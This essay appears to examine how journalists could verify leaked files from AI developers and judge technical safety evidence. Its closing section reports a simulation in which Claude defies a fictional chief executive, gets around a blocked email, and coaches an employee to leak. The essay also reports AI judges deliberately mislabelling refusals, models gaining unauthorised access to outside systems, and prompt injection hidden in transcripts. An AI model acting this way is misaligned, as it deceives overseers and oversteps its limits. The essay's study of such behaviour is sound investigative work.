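Newsrooms already use AI to search large collections, and it works best on narrow tasks. For its 2018 Implant Files investigation, ICIJ analysed more than eight million reports of problems with medical devices. Some reports filed under categories such as malfunction described a death indirectly ("the patient expired"). A machine-learning program that detected such wording helped uncover over 2,100 deaths, which journalists then checked, according to GIJN's *Leveraging AI and Technology to Investigate Power*. A similar program might find incidents in an AI company's logs that engineers had described in different ways.

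ICIJ's *How we use machine learning to find passports* (2025) describes the work in more detail. ICIJ and two Norwegian partners trained a program to find passport scans. In one investigation, they narrowed more than 110,000 documents to 75,000 that contained images, and the program flagged about 1,000 apparent passports among them. Journalists reviewed each of these three times and ended up with about 500 different passports. The human review was necessary because, in tests, 14 per cent of the images the program flagged were not passports.

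ICIJ kept all data on its own systems during this work. It also refused to publish the program's weights, because an attacker might use them to work out which passports it was trained on. A consortium that trained a program on an AI company's files would need the same protections.

Most newsrooms find it easier to use a chatbot, but that sends the text to the company that runs it. In an investigation of OpenAI, uploading the leaked files to ChatGPT would put them on OpenAI's servers. Even a short question could alert the company if it contained a codename or a phrase from a marked document. If the company had promised not to look, the reporters would still be trusting the company they were investigating. Translation and transcription services carry the same risk if they use a developer's model. ICIJ warned reporters on the Panama Papers against using outside tools such as Google Translate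 on the files, and that rule would matter even more when the investigation is about a company whose model the tools may use.

Dependence on outside technology companies was a familiar worry among journalists by 2026. CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism*, a review of 44 studies, found that it raised concerns about influence and information security. Some newsrooms have rules on this. Swissinfo's *AI Guidelines* (2025), for example, allow staff to put confidential information only into AI tools that the organisation has tested and validated.

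The safer choice is to run a model on the newsroom's own computers. The Norwegian public broadcaster NRK has done this on its own and leased machines. With Lighthouse Reports, it analysed 9,000 court verdicts and found that wealthy defendants received lighter sentences than poor ones, according to the programme for Dataharvest (2026), a journalism conference. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, for the most sensitive data. Where the model runs matters more than who made it, because if reporters ran one of Meta's downloadable models on an offline computer, Meta would learn nothing about their questions.

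Running local models takes money and expertise that small newsrooms often lack. Like any language model, local models can also invent facts or links between people. CNTI found that some newsrooms had abandoned otherwise high-performing tools because their results were unreliable. Simpler software sometimes works better. CalMatters, a Californian newsroom, stopped using generative AI to extract data from disclosure forms and went back to a free program for reading PDFs, according to GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*.

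Using AI models to read leaked AI safety files would cause some additional problems. NRK turned to local models partly because others refused to process the material it was investigating, which included pornographic films. A model might likewise refuse to read test transcripts about weapons or hacking. The transcripts could also contain prompts written to make a model ignore its instructions, and the model reading them might follow them. Its summary could then omit the most important pages, and a reporter would find out only by checking it against the originals.

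## How leaked documents are authenticated and checked

Once the partners can search a leak, they have to decide how far to trust it. A document may be forged, contain false information, or mislead because related documents are missing. Authentication means showing that a document is what it appears to be, so it deals only with forgery.

A leaked document can be genuine and still be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a consortium receives a memo in which an engineer at an AI developer writes that a model failed a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The engineer could be mistaken about the result. The engineer could also be right about that test, but the model could have passed ten later tests that nobody leaked.

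### The checks, in order

Reporters usually begin with provenance, the history of who made a document and who has handled it since. The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) shows how poor handling can make files harder to authenticate. The newspaper had obtained a portable drive supposedly holding data from a laptop that belonged to Hunter Biden, son of then-President Joe Biden. Two security experts, working separately, found no clear evidence of tampering, but earlier handling had damaged files that would have helped them detect it. They could not reach a firm conclusion about most of the data. CBS News, which commissioned a review of its own copy, noted that some circulating versions appeared to contain data added after April 2019. A newsroom should therefore try to get the earliest copy and work only on duplicates of it.

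Metadata, the technical information stored with a file, may include when someone created it and with what software. Anyone with some skill can edit metadata, so reporters look for mistakes a forger would be likely to make. Bloomberg News (2025) looked for them in thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and had four outside experts review its methods. According to *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025), the hidden technical details in spot-checked emails matched what each email provider used at the time. Bloomberg's reporters argued that a forger would struggle to keep so many details consistent over two decades of mail.

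Documents from the same organisation should also resemble each other. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubted a supposedly secret Chinese document that a journalist had published, partly because it had the wrong kind of label and its language did not match the usual style. Reporters with a large leak can compare the documents in it with each other. A consortium with three memos from an AI safety team would have much less to compare, and might need former employees who remember the company's writing style.

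Reporters then compare the documents with records from outside the leak. The Washington Post used Swedish government records to confirm emails about office space that Hunter Biden had rented, and bank documents from Senate investigators to confirm other emails. For a leak from an AI developer, reporters could use system cards, court filings and release dates. A forger can read those too, so a match is stronger evidence if the fact was not yet public when the source handed over the document.

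Reporters can also ask people who did not supply the document to confirm it, as The Washington Post did with other recipients of the emails. Such corroboration, or support from evidence that does not depend on the first source, can also help show that a document's contents are true. When ICIJ obtained secret Chinese government documents on the internment of Muslim minorities, it spent months checking them with NBC and other partners. NBC's reports combined the documents with satellite images and the accounts of two Uighur women, according to IRE, an American association of investigative journalists.

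Before publishing, reporters put their findings to the subject of the story and include the response, a practice called the right of reply. ICIJ sent its letters for the Pandora Papers a month before publication, according to Romera. The response sometimes settles whether a document is genuine, as when Meta confirmed that its leaked chatbot guidelines were authentic. A refusal to comment proves little either way. Giving the subject a copy of the file can expose the source, as happened with Reality Winner, so it may be safer to describe the contents.

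The last step is to check the story itself. At ICIJ, fact-checkers and data journalists check every fact and data point, according to Romera. In a story about an AI company, they would need to distinguish "an engineer wrote that the test failed" from "the test failed", because the engineer's memo alone would support only the first wording.

### What an email signature can prove

Some emails carry stronger evidence than any of this, in the form of a DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) signature. Mail servers add these signatures to outgoing messages to help other servers filter out spam with forged senders. The sending server reduces the text and some of the headers, such as the sender and date, to a short string called a hash, which would be different if even one letter changed. The server signs the hash with a private key and attaches the signature to the email. The owner of the domain (the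 part of the address after the @) publishes a matching public key online. Years later, a reporter can recompute the hash and use the public key to check it against the signature. If they match, nobody has altered the signed parts since the server signed them.

The Washington Post's experts used DKIM signatures to verify nearly 22,000 of the 129,000 emails on the Hunter Biden drive, or about 17 per cent. Bloomberg verified a larger share of the Epstein emails, roughly 45 per cent for 2013 to 2022, according to its method note as quoted by a Hacker News reader. The share rose from about 20 per cent in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020, as more servers adopted DKIM.

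An email that fails the DKIM check may still be genuine. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains that some servers make tiny changes to a message, such as adding a space, that change the hash. The public key may also have disappeared, although enthusiasts archive many old keys. The reporter needs the original message, because ordinary forwarding strips the headers. Those headers normally identify the account that received the email, so a newsroom protecting an insider should run the check itself and keep the file private.

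ProPublica had to use a related method in 2017, when a source forwarded abusive emails from Marc Kasowitz, a lawyer for President Trump. His law firm's server did not add DKIM signatures, but Google had added another kind, called ARC, when the emails reached the source's Gmail account. The ARC signature showed that the reporters had exactly what the source had received. A spokesman for Kasowitz then told ProPublica that the lawyer intended to apologise, which removed any remaining doubt about who had written them.

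Without such an admission, who wrote an email can be uncertain even if the signature is valid. Callas (2016), who helped design DKIM, warned in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* that it authenticates a domain, not a person. He pointed out that one user of a mail system may be able to send a message under another's name and still get a valid signature. A hacker who steals the server's private key can sign any message, with any date.

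A forger may not need to steal the key if it is weak. secvuln.info's *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* reported a scan of 355,055 DKIM keys that found 855 with a known flaw that made forgery trivial, including some at Cisco and Oracle. Older keys also get weaker as attacks improve. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents and human cryptographers found cheaper ways to attack 1024-bit RSA, a key type that many mail servers have used. Keys of 2048 bits remain secure. Anyone who broke an old key could use it to sign a new email with an old date.

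A company could deliberately make its old email signatures worthless as evidence. Matthew Green, one of the experts the Washington Post later hired, urged Google in his blog Cryptography Engineering (2020) to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old Gmail message, so thieves could no longer prove that stolen mail was real. If an AI developer did the same with its own mail, a newsroom would have to show that it held the email before the developer published the key, for instance by having registered the email's hash with a public timestamping service.

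DKIM would cover only part of the evidence from an AI company. Slack messages, shared documents and test logs do not carry DKIM signatures, so reporters would have to rely more on the other checks.

### How confidence adds up

Reporters rarely put numbers on their confidence, but a simple calculation shows why some confirmations are stronger evidence than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a consortium is initially 20 per cent confident that an unsigned memo is genuine. The odds that it is genuine are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the memo were genuine than if it were forged.

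The memo contains internal details, such as a project codename and the right names for a team's test runs, that are ten times likelier in a genuine memo:

0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and 2.5 ÷ (1 + 2.5) ≈ 71 per cent

An insider who did not supply the memo then remembers receiving it at work. Such a confirmation is eight times likelier if the memo is genuine:

2.5 × 8 = 20, and 20 ÷ (1 + 20) ≈ 95 per cent

Now suppose the insider has seen only the copy of the memo that the consortium's source was passing around. The insider would vouch for a good forgery as readily as for the real memo, so their word multiplies the odds by 1 and confidence stays at 71 per cent. Reporters therefore need to ask people how they know a document is real as well as whether they think it is.

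Even if each memo is 95 per cent likely to be genuine, a consortium that published 20 such memos would expect about one to be a forgery. The calculation also covers only whether a memo is genuine, and its author could still be wrong.

### The Anthropic drafts

In March 2026 Fortune had to authenticate documents from Anthropic, a frontier developer. The company stored its website files in a system that made each upload public unless someone changed a setting, according to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Most seemed to be leftover images and logos, but the files also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and a draft blog post about an unreleased AI model.

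Two outside experts examined the material: Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and, at Fortune's request, Alexandre Pauwels, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. The draft had headings and a publication date, as a page for a planned launch would. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic's draft called the model Claude Mythos, described it as the company's most powerful yet and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The provenance was unusually good because the files were still on a system Anthropic used, so reporters did not have to trust a source's copy.

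Fortune then contacted Anthropic, which closed off access and blamed human error. The company confirmed that it was testing a new model with some customers, and called it a "step change" and its most capable so far. It also said the model showed meaningful advances in cybersecurity, but the statement Fortune quoted did not repeat the draft's much stronger claim that the model was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

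Anthropic described the files as early drafts, and there is some evidence for this. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that two versions of the post later surfaced online. They differed only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other, and gave the same reason for choosing it. Whoever changed the name missed the subtitle, so the Capybara version still announced Claude Mythos.

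The drafts were good evidence that someone at Anthropic had prepared the text and that the company was at least considering a cautious release. They could not show that the company had approved the text or settled on a name, or that the model was as capable as the draft claimed. Checking its capabilities would have required test results or access to the model. The slow release was still only a plan in March. Anthropic later carried it out, announcing Mythos in April under tight restrictions and releasing a model of the same class to the public in June, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

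The files also came from a store of website material, so they were a poor sample of what Anthropic's staff knew about the model's risks. A draft announcement contains safety claims the company has not yet published, and reporters would still need internal papers, such as test logs, to check them.

### Forged documents

AI has made convincing forgeries much easier to produce. In January 2026 Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted an anonymous Reddit user who had written a popular post about a food delivery app. The user claimed to be an engineer at the company and said it gave drivers a "desperation score" so that it could offer them lower pay. The supposed engineer sent Newton a photograph of an Uber Eats badge and, the next day, an 18-page "confidential" paper full of charts and formulas, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that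 fooled Reddit*.

Newton admitted that the paper fooled him at first, because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. The paper also supported every accusation in the post, including some that didn't belong in a paper about software. Newton grew suspicious when the sender pressed him about when he would publish and could not name a colleague who might help explain the paper. He then asked Google's Gemini about the badge, which detected a hidden watermark that Google adds to images from its own AI. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company pointed out mistakes in the document. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the sender said goodbye and later deleted the account.

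Software for detecting AI-written text was less helpful. The Verge tried eight tools on the original Reddit post. Five classified it as probably AI-generated, two classified it as human-written and one was inconclusive, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. Even a reliable detector would not settle whether a document leaked from an AI company was authentic, because staff there may well use AI to write genuine memos.

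Easier forgery weakens some of the evidence used in the calculation above. Realistic internal detail was once persuasive because it was hard to invent, but a forger can now give a language model the long technical reports that AI developers publish as examples of house style. If internal details were only twice as likely in a genuine memo, instead of ten times, they would raise confidence from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. The independent insider would then raise it to 80 per cent instead of 95. Newsrooms will probably have to rely more on people and signatures, and less on whether a document looks right.

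Forgers also mix false documents with real ones. Newton recalled that Russian military intelligence leaked both real and fake emails before France's 2017 presidential election, and that the real ones made the fakes more believable. Reporters therefore have to check each document they plan to use, rather than authenticate a sample and assume the rest is genuine.

A forger may be trying to gain access to a newsroom's files rather than to plant a false story. In June 2025 a supposed Chinese whistleblower emailed an ICIJ reporter a link to what were described as secret documents. The email account was in someone else's name, and some phrases sounded AI-generated. ICIJ concluded that the link was probably an attempt to steal the reporter's login details and find information about sources. A consortium should open strangers' files only on an offline computer, as newsrooms with SecureDrop do.

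### Selective leaks

A source can mislead reporters without forging anything. A rival developer could leak the one bad test result and withhold the good ones, and a company in a lawsuit could file only the emails that help its case. The documents would still pass every authenticity check. Reporters can use DKIM to confirm that nobody changed an email, but not to detect that the source deleted the reply. Bloomberg found no meaningful evidence of fakery in the Epstein emails, but found that someone had deleted some of them.

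Political allies can also control who gets to check the material. Before the 2020 election, Rudy Giuliani and the Republican strategist Steve Bannon refused or ignored the Washington Post's repeated requests for a copy of the Hunter Biden data, according to a Washington Post passage that Fox News quoted. The New York Post was already publishing stories based on the data.

A leak can be one-sided even if nobody intended it to be. Files from a Chinese hacking contractor appeared on GitHub in 2024. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google's security firm Mandiant, told Michigan Public (2024) that they seemed authentic, but he called the leak "narrow" as well as "deep". The files could reveal a lot about one contractor without showing whether others worked the same way.

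How much it matters that a leak is incomplete depends on the claim being checked. One genuine document can disprove a denial that something happened, regardless of who leaked it or why, but a few transcripts of a model complying with dangerous requests show very little about whether it usually refuses them. Reporters can ask the source for the whole email thread, and look for gaps in numbered test runs or mentions of attachments they don't have. They can also ask the company for whatever is missing, which gives it a chance to show that the leak is misleading.

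### What more newsrooms add

Partners in a consortium can strengthen all of these checks if they bring different evidence. One may know a former employee of the developer, while another can get records from a regulator in its own country. According to *Infrastructuring Collaborations Around the Panama and Paradise Papers*, by Díaz-Struck, Schilis-Gallego and Romera, reporters on ICIJ's projects use the shared forum to cross-check what they find. A partner who knows the subject may notice that a colleague has misread a technical term, although judging the test results takes more specialised skill.

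If ten newsrooms read the same copy of a document and rely on the same expert, they have made only one check, though repetition can make it look like several. The Nation's *The 'Tiananmen Papers'* gives an example from the coverage of documents that supposedly recorded how Chinese leaders decided to crush the 1989 protests. CBS's 60 Minutes said that experts had "authenticated" the documents, and CBS Evening News then quoted that statement. The second report added no evidence, but a viewer might have counted it as another confirmation.

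A consortium can make the same mistake without noticing, because reporters hide their sources' names even from partners. Suppose two newsrooms each find an insider who confirms the memo in the earlier example. If they count these as separate confirmations, the odds rise to 2.5 × 8 × 8 = 160 to 1, a probability of more than 99 per cent. If both have spoken to the same person, the correct figure is still 95 per cent. To avoid this, a single trusted editor can learn who the insiders are and how each saw the document, then tell the partners only how many independent confirmations they have.

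## Whether reporters can judge technical safety evidence

After a consortium confirms that a leaked test log is genuine, it still has to work out what the result means. Most reporters have never tested an AI model, so they could misread a genuine log and publish a false story.

### The case that they cannot

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely tells outsiders exactly how a developer ran a test, whether the result would hold in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A leak might fill some of these gaps, but they also argued that many of the confidential details take an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or promote audits of them, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the difficulty is real. A reporter who can't follow the tests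 can hire an expert, but will struggle to judge whether that expert is competent or just confident.

Even developers can miss things in their own records. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. It had left the search to an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts. The company found a fourth incident in those transcripts in August, while preparing files for the evaluator METR. Reporters with a partial copy of such files could easily miss more.

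The fourth incident also suggests that the case against reporters is too sweeping. Anthropic needed only the right files to find it, not a better test. Many questions about a safety claim can likewise be answered by finding the right files, which reporters are good at.

### One claim taken apart

Suppose a developer announces that it tested the released model for help with biological weapons and that the model scored below the company's threshold. Reporters could check much of this without scientific training. Test logs would show whether anyone ran the tests, when and for how long. Developers normally give each saved version of a model an identifier, so a reporter could compare the version in the log with the one the company released. If they differ, the company tested a different version from the one it released, as insiders said OpenAI had done. Emails could show who objected, and old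 drafts of the safety framework could show that the company raised the threshold after seeing the score.

Reporters can also look for missing results. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's system cards, objected that the company had several times described a test without disclosing the result. A consortium could list such gaps and search leaked material for the missing results.

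Interpreting the score takes more care. Say the threshold is 50 per cent and the model answered 46 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those the company might have asked, the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 56 per cent. The developer could accurately state that the model scored below the threshold, but anyone who knows basic statistics could see that the test was too small to show that its true score was below 50 per cent.

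Judging whether the testers measured the model's full ability takes more expertise. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton reported in *TASTE* that one model, Fable 5, answered 48 per cent of their questions correctly at low reasoning effort and 60 per cent at maximum effort. A developer that wanted a low score on a weapons test could choose low effort. The configuration file would show the setting used, and a specialist would know to look for it.

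Reporters will probably find it hardest to judge whether a low score means the model is safe. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that developers rely too heavily on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and should instead measure uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from the model. An uplift study might give one group the model and another only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how far each gets. A model could fail a virology exam and still help a beginner past the one step that had stopped them, though even a model that passes may add nothing to what a textbook provides.

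The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a method between the two. Experts write marking guidance for a long scientific task, and software uses it to score the model's instructions. This is quick and cheap, but the score does not show whether a person could follow the instructions in a laboratory. A reporter would need a biologist to judge whether any of these tests was hard enough, and the biologist might need to use the model before answering.

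The table sets out what each source of evidence can establish for the four kinds of safety claim.

| Kind of claim | Documents | Interviews | Technical partners | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct:** "we tested before release" | Often settle it, through dates, versions, test lengths and written objections | Explain what the files omit, such as spoken pressure to finish early | Judge whether the tests amounted to serious work | Adds little, because it cannot show what staff did |
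| **Event:** "we had no such incident" | One genuine record can disprove it, but no set of files can fully confirm it | Reveal incidents that nobody wrote down | Reconstruct what happened from logs or affected computers | Shows that such an incident could happen, not that it did |
| **Measurement:** "the model scored below the threshold" | Establish the score, the settings and any discarded runs | Explain why staff chose a test or dropped a result | Judge the difficulty, the grading and the margin of error | Allows a repeat of the test, if the version and settings match |
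| **Argument:** "the risk is acceptable" | Show that staff doubted a premise | Bring out disagreements and the reasons for them | Find weak premises, though experts may still disagree about the conclusion | Can disprove a premise, such as "users cannot bypass the safeguards", but not decide how much risk is acceptable |

### The Pegasus forensics

Reporters have had most success with technical evidence when the question was whether something had happened. In the Pegasus Project of 2021, more than 80 journalists from 17 organisations investigated NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells governments Pegasus, a program for hacking phones. Forbidden Stories and the human rights group Amnesty International had obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as targets. The list contained no names and no proof that anyone had hacked the phones.

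Reporters identified the owners of over 1,000 numbers, according to OCCRP, one of the partners. Amnesty's Security Lab then examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus on 37. It concluded that 23 had been infected and that someone had tried to infect the other 14. The tests on the remaining 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

The lab relied on iPhone records of web addresses and of programs that use the network. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) gives a timeline for the phone of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist. At 14:45:45 on 11 February 2019, the phone stored data from a web address that Amnesty had linked to NSO. Nine seconds later, a file appeared that probably stopped the phone from reporting crashes to Apple. Two seconds after that, a program called "bh" was running. Researchers already knew the name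 from Pegasus code recovered in 2016 from an attack on the phone of an activist in the United Arab Emirates. The lab could therefore link the attack on Radi's phone to NSO through both the web address and the program.

The timing of the attacks also connected the phones to the leaked list. On 27 phones, the lab found 84 traces whose timing closely matched when the numbers had appeared on the list. In 59 cases the trace followed within 20 minutes, and in 15 of those within one minute. Coincidence is a poor explanation, because a trace appearing at a random moment in a year would have about a 1 in 26,000 chance (20 ÷ 525,600 minutes) of falling in one particular 20-minute period.

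Amnesty was not a neutral partner, because it campaigns against the abuse of spyware and had stepped up its research on NSO after discovering in 2018 that someone had targeted one of its staff. Amnesty and Forbidden Stories therefore asked Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, to review the work, and gave it backups of several phones without saying whose they were. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) confirmed infections in four of the backups and judged the method sound. Of Amnesty's 45 Pegasus program names, 28 were also on a list Citizen Lab had compiled itself, and Citizen Lab had never seen any of the 45 in a legitimate app. Citizen Lab disclosed that Amnesty and Citizen Lab had exchanged lists of suspected NSO web domains a year earlier, so their findings were not completely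 independent.

NSO rejected all of it. In replies collected in OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* (2021), the company and its lawyers suggested that the numbers came from a widely available service for checking whether a phone is connected to a network. They called the forensic report a chain of assumptions built on earlier assumptions. NSO's chief executive later told the Washington Post that the company was investigating and would find that "some of this will be true", but he still denied that the list showed Pegasus targets.

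The objection to the list had some merit. OCCRP acknowledged that the numbers could have come from a service that checks whether phones are on, which a government might use before attacking a phone. It also acknowledged that reporters could not prove who had compiled the list or how it was used. The objection to the forensics was weaker, because other people could test the findings. Amnesty published its software and a set of 700 web domains linked to Pegasus. France's national cybersecurity agency later confirmed that Pegasus had infected the phones of two journalists at the French news site Mediapart. A later Forbidden Stories article cited evidence of traces on the phones of seven members of the French government.

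Even so, the forensics covered only a small, unrepresentative group of phones. The 37 positive results out of 67 are not reliable evidence about the other numbers on the list, and an inconclusive test did not show that a phone was clean.

Reporters could investigate an AI incident the same way if it left traces on computers outside the company, as the takeover of the German wiki did.

### COMPAS and the meaning of a fair score

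In 2016 ProPublica tested whether COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, was biased against black defendants. American courts use the scores in decisions such as whether to hold someone before trial. ProPublica tested the scores without seeing the software that produced them.

The reporters used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They kept the 11,757 who had been scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. For most of the analysis, they counted someone as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, a period they took from the guide published by Northpointe,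 the company behind COMPAS.

ProPublica then compared the program's mistakes by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, "unequivocally" rejected the finding of bias. It argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. COMPAS did well on that measure, even in ProPublica's own figures. Among those it rated medium or high risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

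Both comparisons were correct. Later in 2016, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and, working separately, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved that these kinds of fairness measures generally conflict when one group reoffends more often than another.

Suppose, for example, that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group reoffend, and 400 of the 1,000 in another. In both groups, a score flags 60 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, of whom 300 reoffend. The other 200 are false alarms, or 40 per cent of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the second group it flags 400 people, of whom 240 reoffend. The other 160 are false alarms, or 27 per cent of the 600 people who do not reoffend.

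The general formula is:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Suppose a risk score flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of flagged people in each group reoffend. If the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, their false alarm rates must also differ, unless the score never raises a false alarm or never flags a reoffender. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

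Technical skill could not settle which measure a fair score should satisfy, so ProPublica's question about measurement became an argument about values. A consortium's story about an AI safety threshold could lead to a similar dispute, in which the developer accepts every number but defends a different standard.

ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to find mistakes. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* admitted that four of 10,985 defendants had faulty time records, but said that excluding them would not change the outcome. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious error. ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which made reoffending look more common than it was. This did not affect the false alarm rates, because ProPublica had calculated them only from people who did not reoffend. Northpointe disputed the analysis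 but declined to share its own calculations, calling them proprietary, according to Privacy International.

Checking a safety claim by counting outcomes requires thousands of cases with known outcomes. Reporters might be able to do this for a common failure, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. They could not do it for a claim about catastrophic risk, because a developer's safety threshold is supposed to prevent the catastrophe before there are any outcomes to count.

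### Two stories that misfired

In January 2017 the Guardian reported that WhatsApp had a "backdoor" through which its owner, Facebook, could read encrypted messages. The story relied on a genuine finding by Tobias Boelter, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. When someone changes phones, WhatsApp gives them a new encryption key. The sender's app then encrypts any undelivered messages again with the new key and sends them without asking the sender. In theory, someone who controlled WhatsApp's servers could use this to intercept those messages.

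In January 2017 the Guardian reported that WhatsApp had a "backdoor" that could expose encrypted messages. Security specialists objected that the feature was a deliberate compromise to avoid losing messages, and that it put few people in real danger. More than 70 of them signed an open letter by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asking for a retraction, because they worried that frightened users would switch to less secure apps. The Guardian soon dropped the word "backdoor", and in June 2017 its readers' editor concluded that the newspaper had overstated the threat. The reporting had described a real feature of the software but misjudged how much it mattered. A consortium could make the same mistake with an alarming transcript from an AI laboratory, and the best protection would be to ask several specialists who were not involved in the discovery how serious it was.

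In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It said 17 people had confirmed parts of the account. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious chips. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert quoted in the story, said he was uneasy because its details closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporter.

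Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another story in 2021, but no one has publicly produced one of the chips. Because the claim was about a physical object, one altered board examined in an independent laboratory would have been stronger evidence than all 17 interviews. Likewise, if a consortium hears that an AI model escaped from a test environment, it should look for the logs or the affected computers before relying on how many people have heard the story.

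### The simulations with Claude

Reporters can also test AI models themselves, but one story that looks like an example reported on someone else's test. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had disobeyed a fictional version of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a simulation. The simulation came from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), which Anthropic had published the week before. Aengus Lynch had led the work as an Anthropic fellow, and two of the other four researchers were Anthropic employees.

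The Bureau read the published transcripts and found that the fictional executive was Amodei, which Anthropic's 14,000-word post did not mention. The Bureau also interviewed Lynch and an outside critic. It asked Anthropic for comment but had received no response when it published.

In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas in a made-up Anthropic safety team. The company was about to announce that its next model could withstand an attack that uses a long series of example exchanges to wear down a model's refusals, even when the attack used 150 examples. Atlas found an older result in which the model had failed at 15 examples. It raised the matter with colleagues and then with the chief executive, who told it he had seen the evidence and would proceed. After the launch, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then passed the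 evidence to a nervous junior employee, Jenny, and helped her word a question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

Another AI model played Jenny and all the other people, following a detailed script. The script barred these characters from suggesting a leak, so Atlas came up with that idea itself. But Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios in which models misbehave, adjusted them along the way and chosen the clearest transcript. They warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking of models. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that such scenarios can be set up to produce a particular outcome. He also said that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to portray AI as very dangerous.

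The simulation therefore shows that Claude can act this way, but not how often it would in a real office. When Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models, Opus 4.7 leaked confidential information directly in three runs, six models did so once each, and the other six, including Opus 4.5, never did. These counts exclude the coaching of employees like Jenny, which the researchers could not reliably score automatically. With so few runs, the true rates are uncertain. By the researchers' statistical method, zero leaks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent, and three leaks with a rate of 5 to 36 per cent. The Bureau made clear that the events were fictional, but reported none of these rates.

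A model may have graded the tests in a leaked log, and the same research shows that such grades can be wrong. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction and asked whether it had complied, so the right answer was always no. When Claude Mythos Preview was told that the honest label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, it gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, it did so 16.7 per cent of the time. They had deliberately chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, and a stricter definition of compliance cut most of the errors. Reporters should still find out who or what graded a test, and have a specialist regrade a sample by hand.

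A consortium could run its own simulations. Lynch and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool, and published their transcripts. Reporters could fix a scenario in advance, run it hundreds of times on several companies' public models and publish every result, including the unremarkable ones. This would avoid some of the problems of searching for a dramatic case.

Testing the public model themselves would not tell reporters much about a developer's internal tests. The public model has safeguards that the version tested internally may have lacked, and the company may update it before the story appears. Models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. If reporters repeated a biological weapons test successfully, the result would be dangerous information that they could not publish or safely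 keep.

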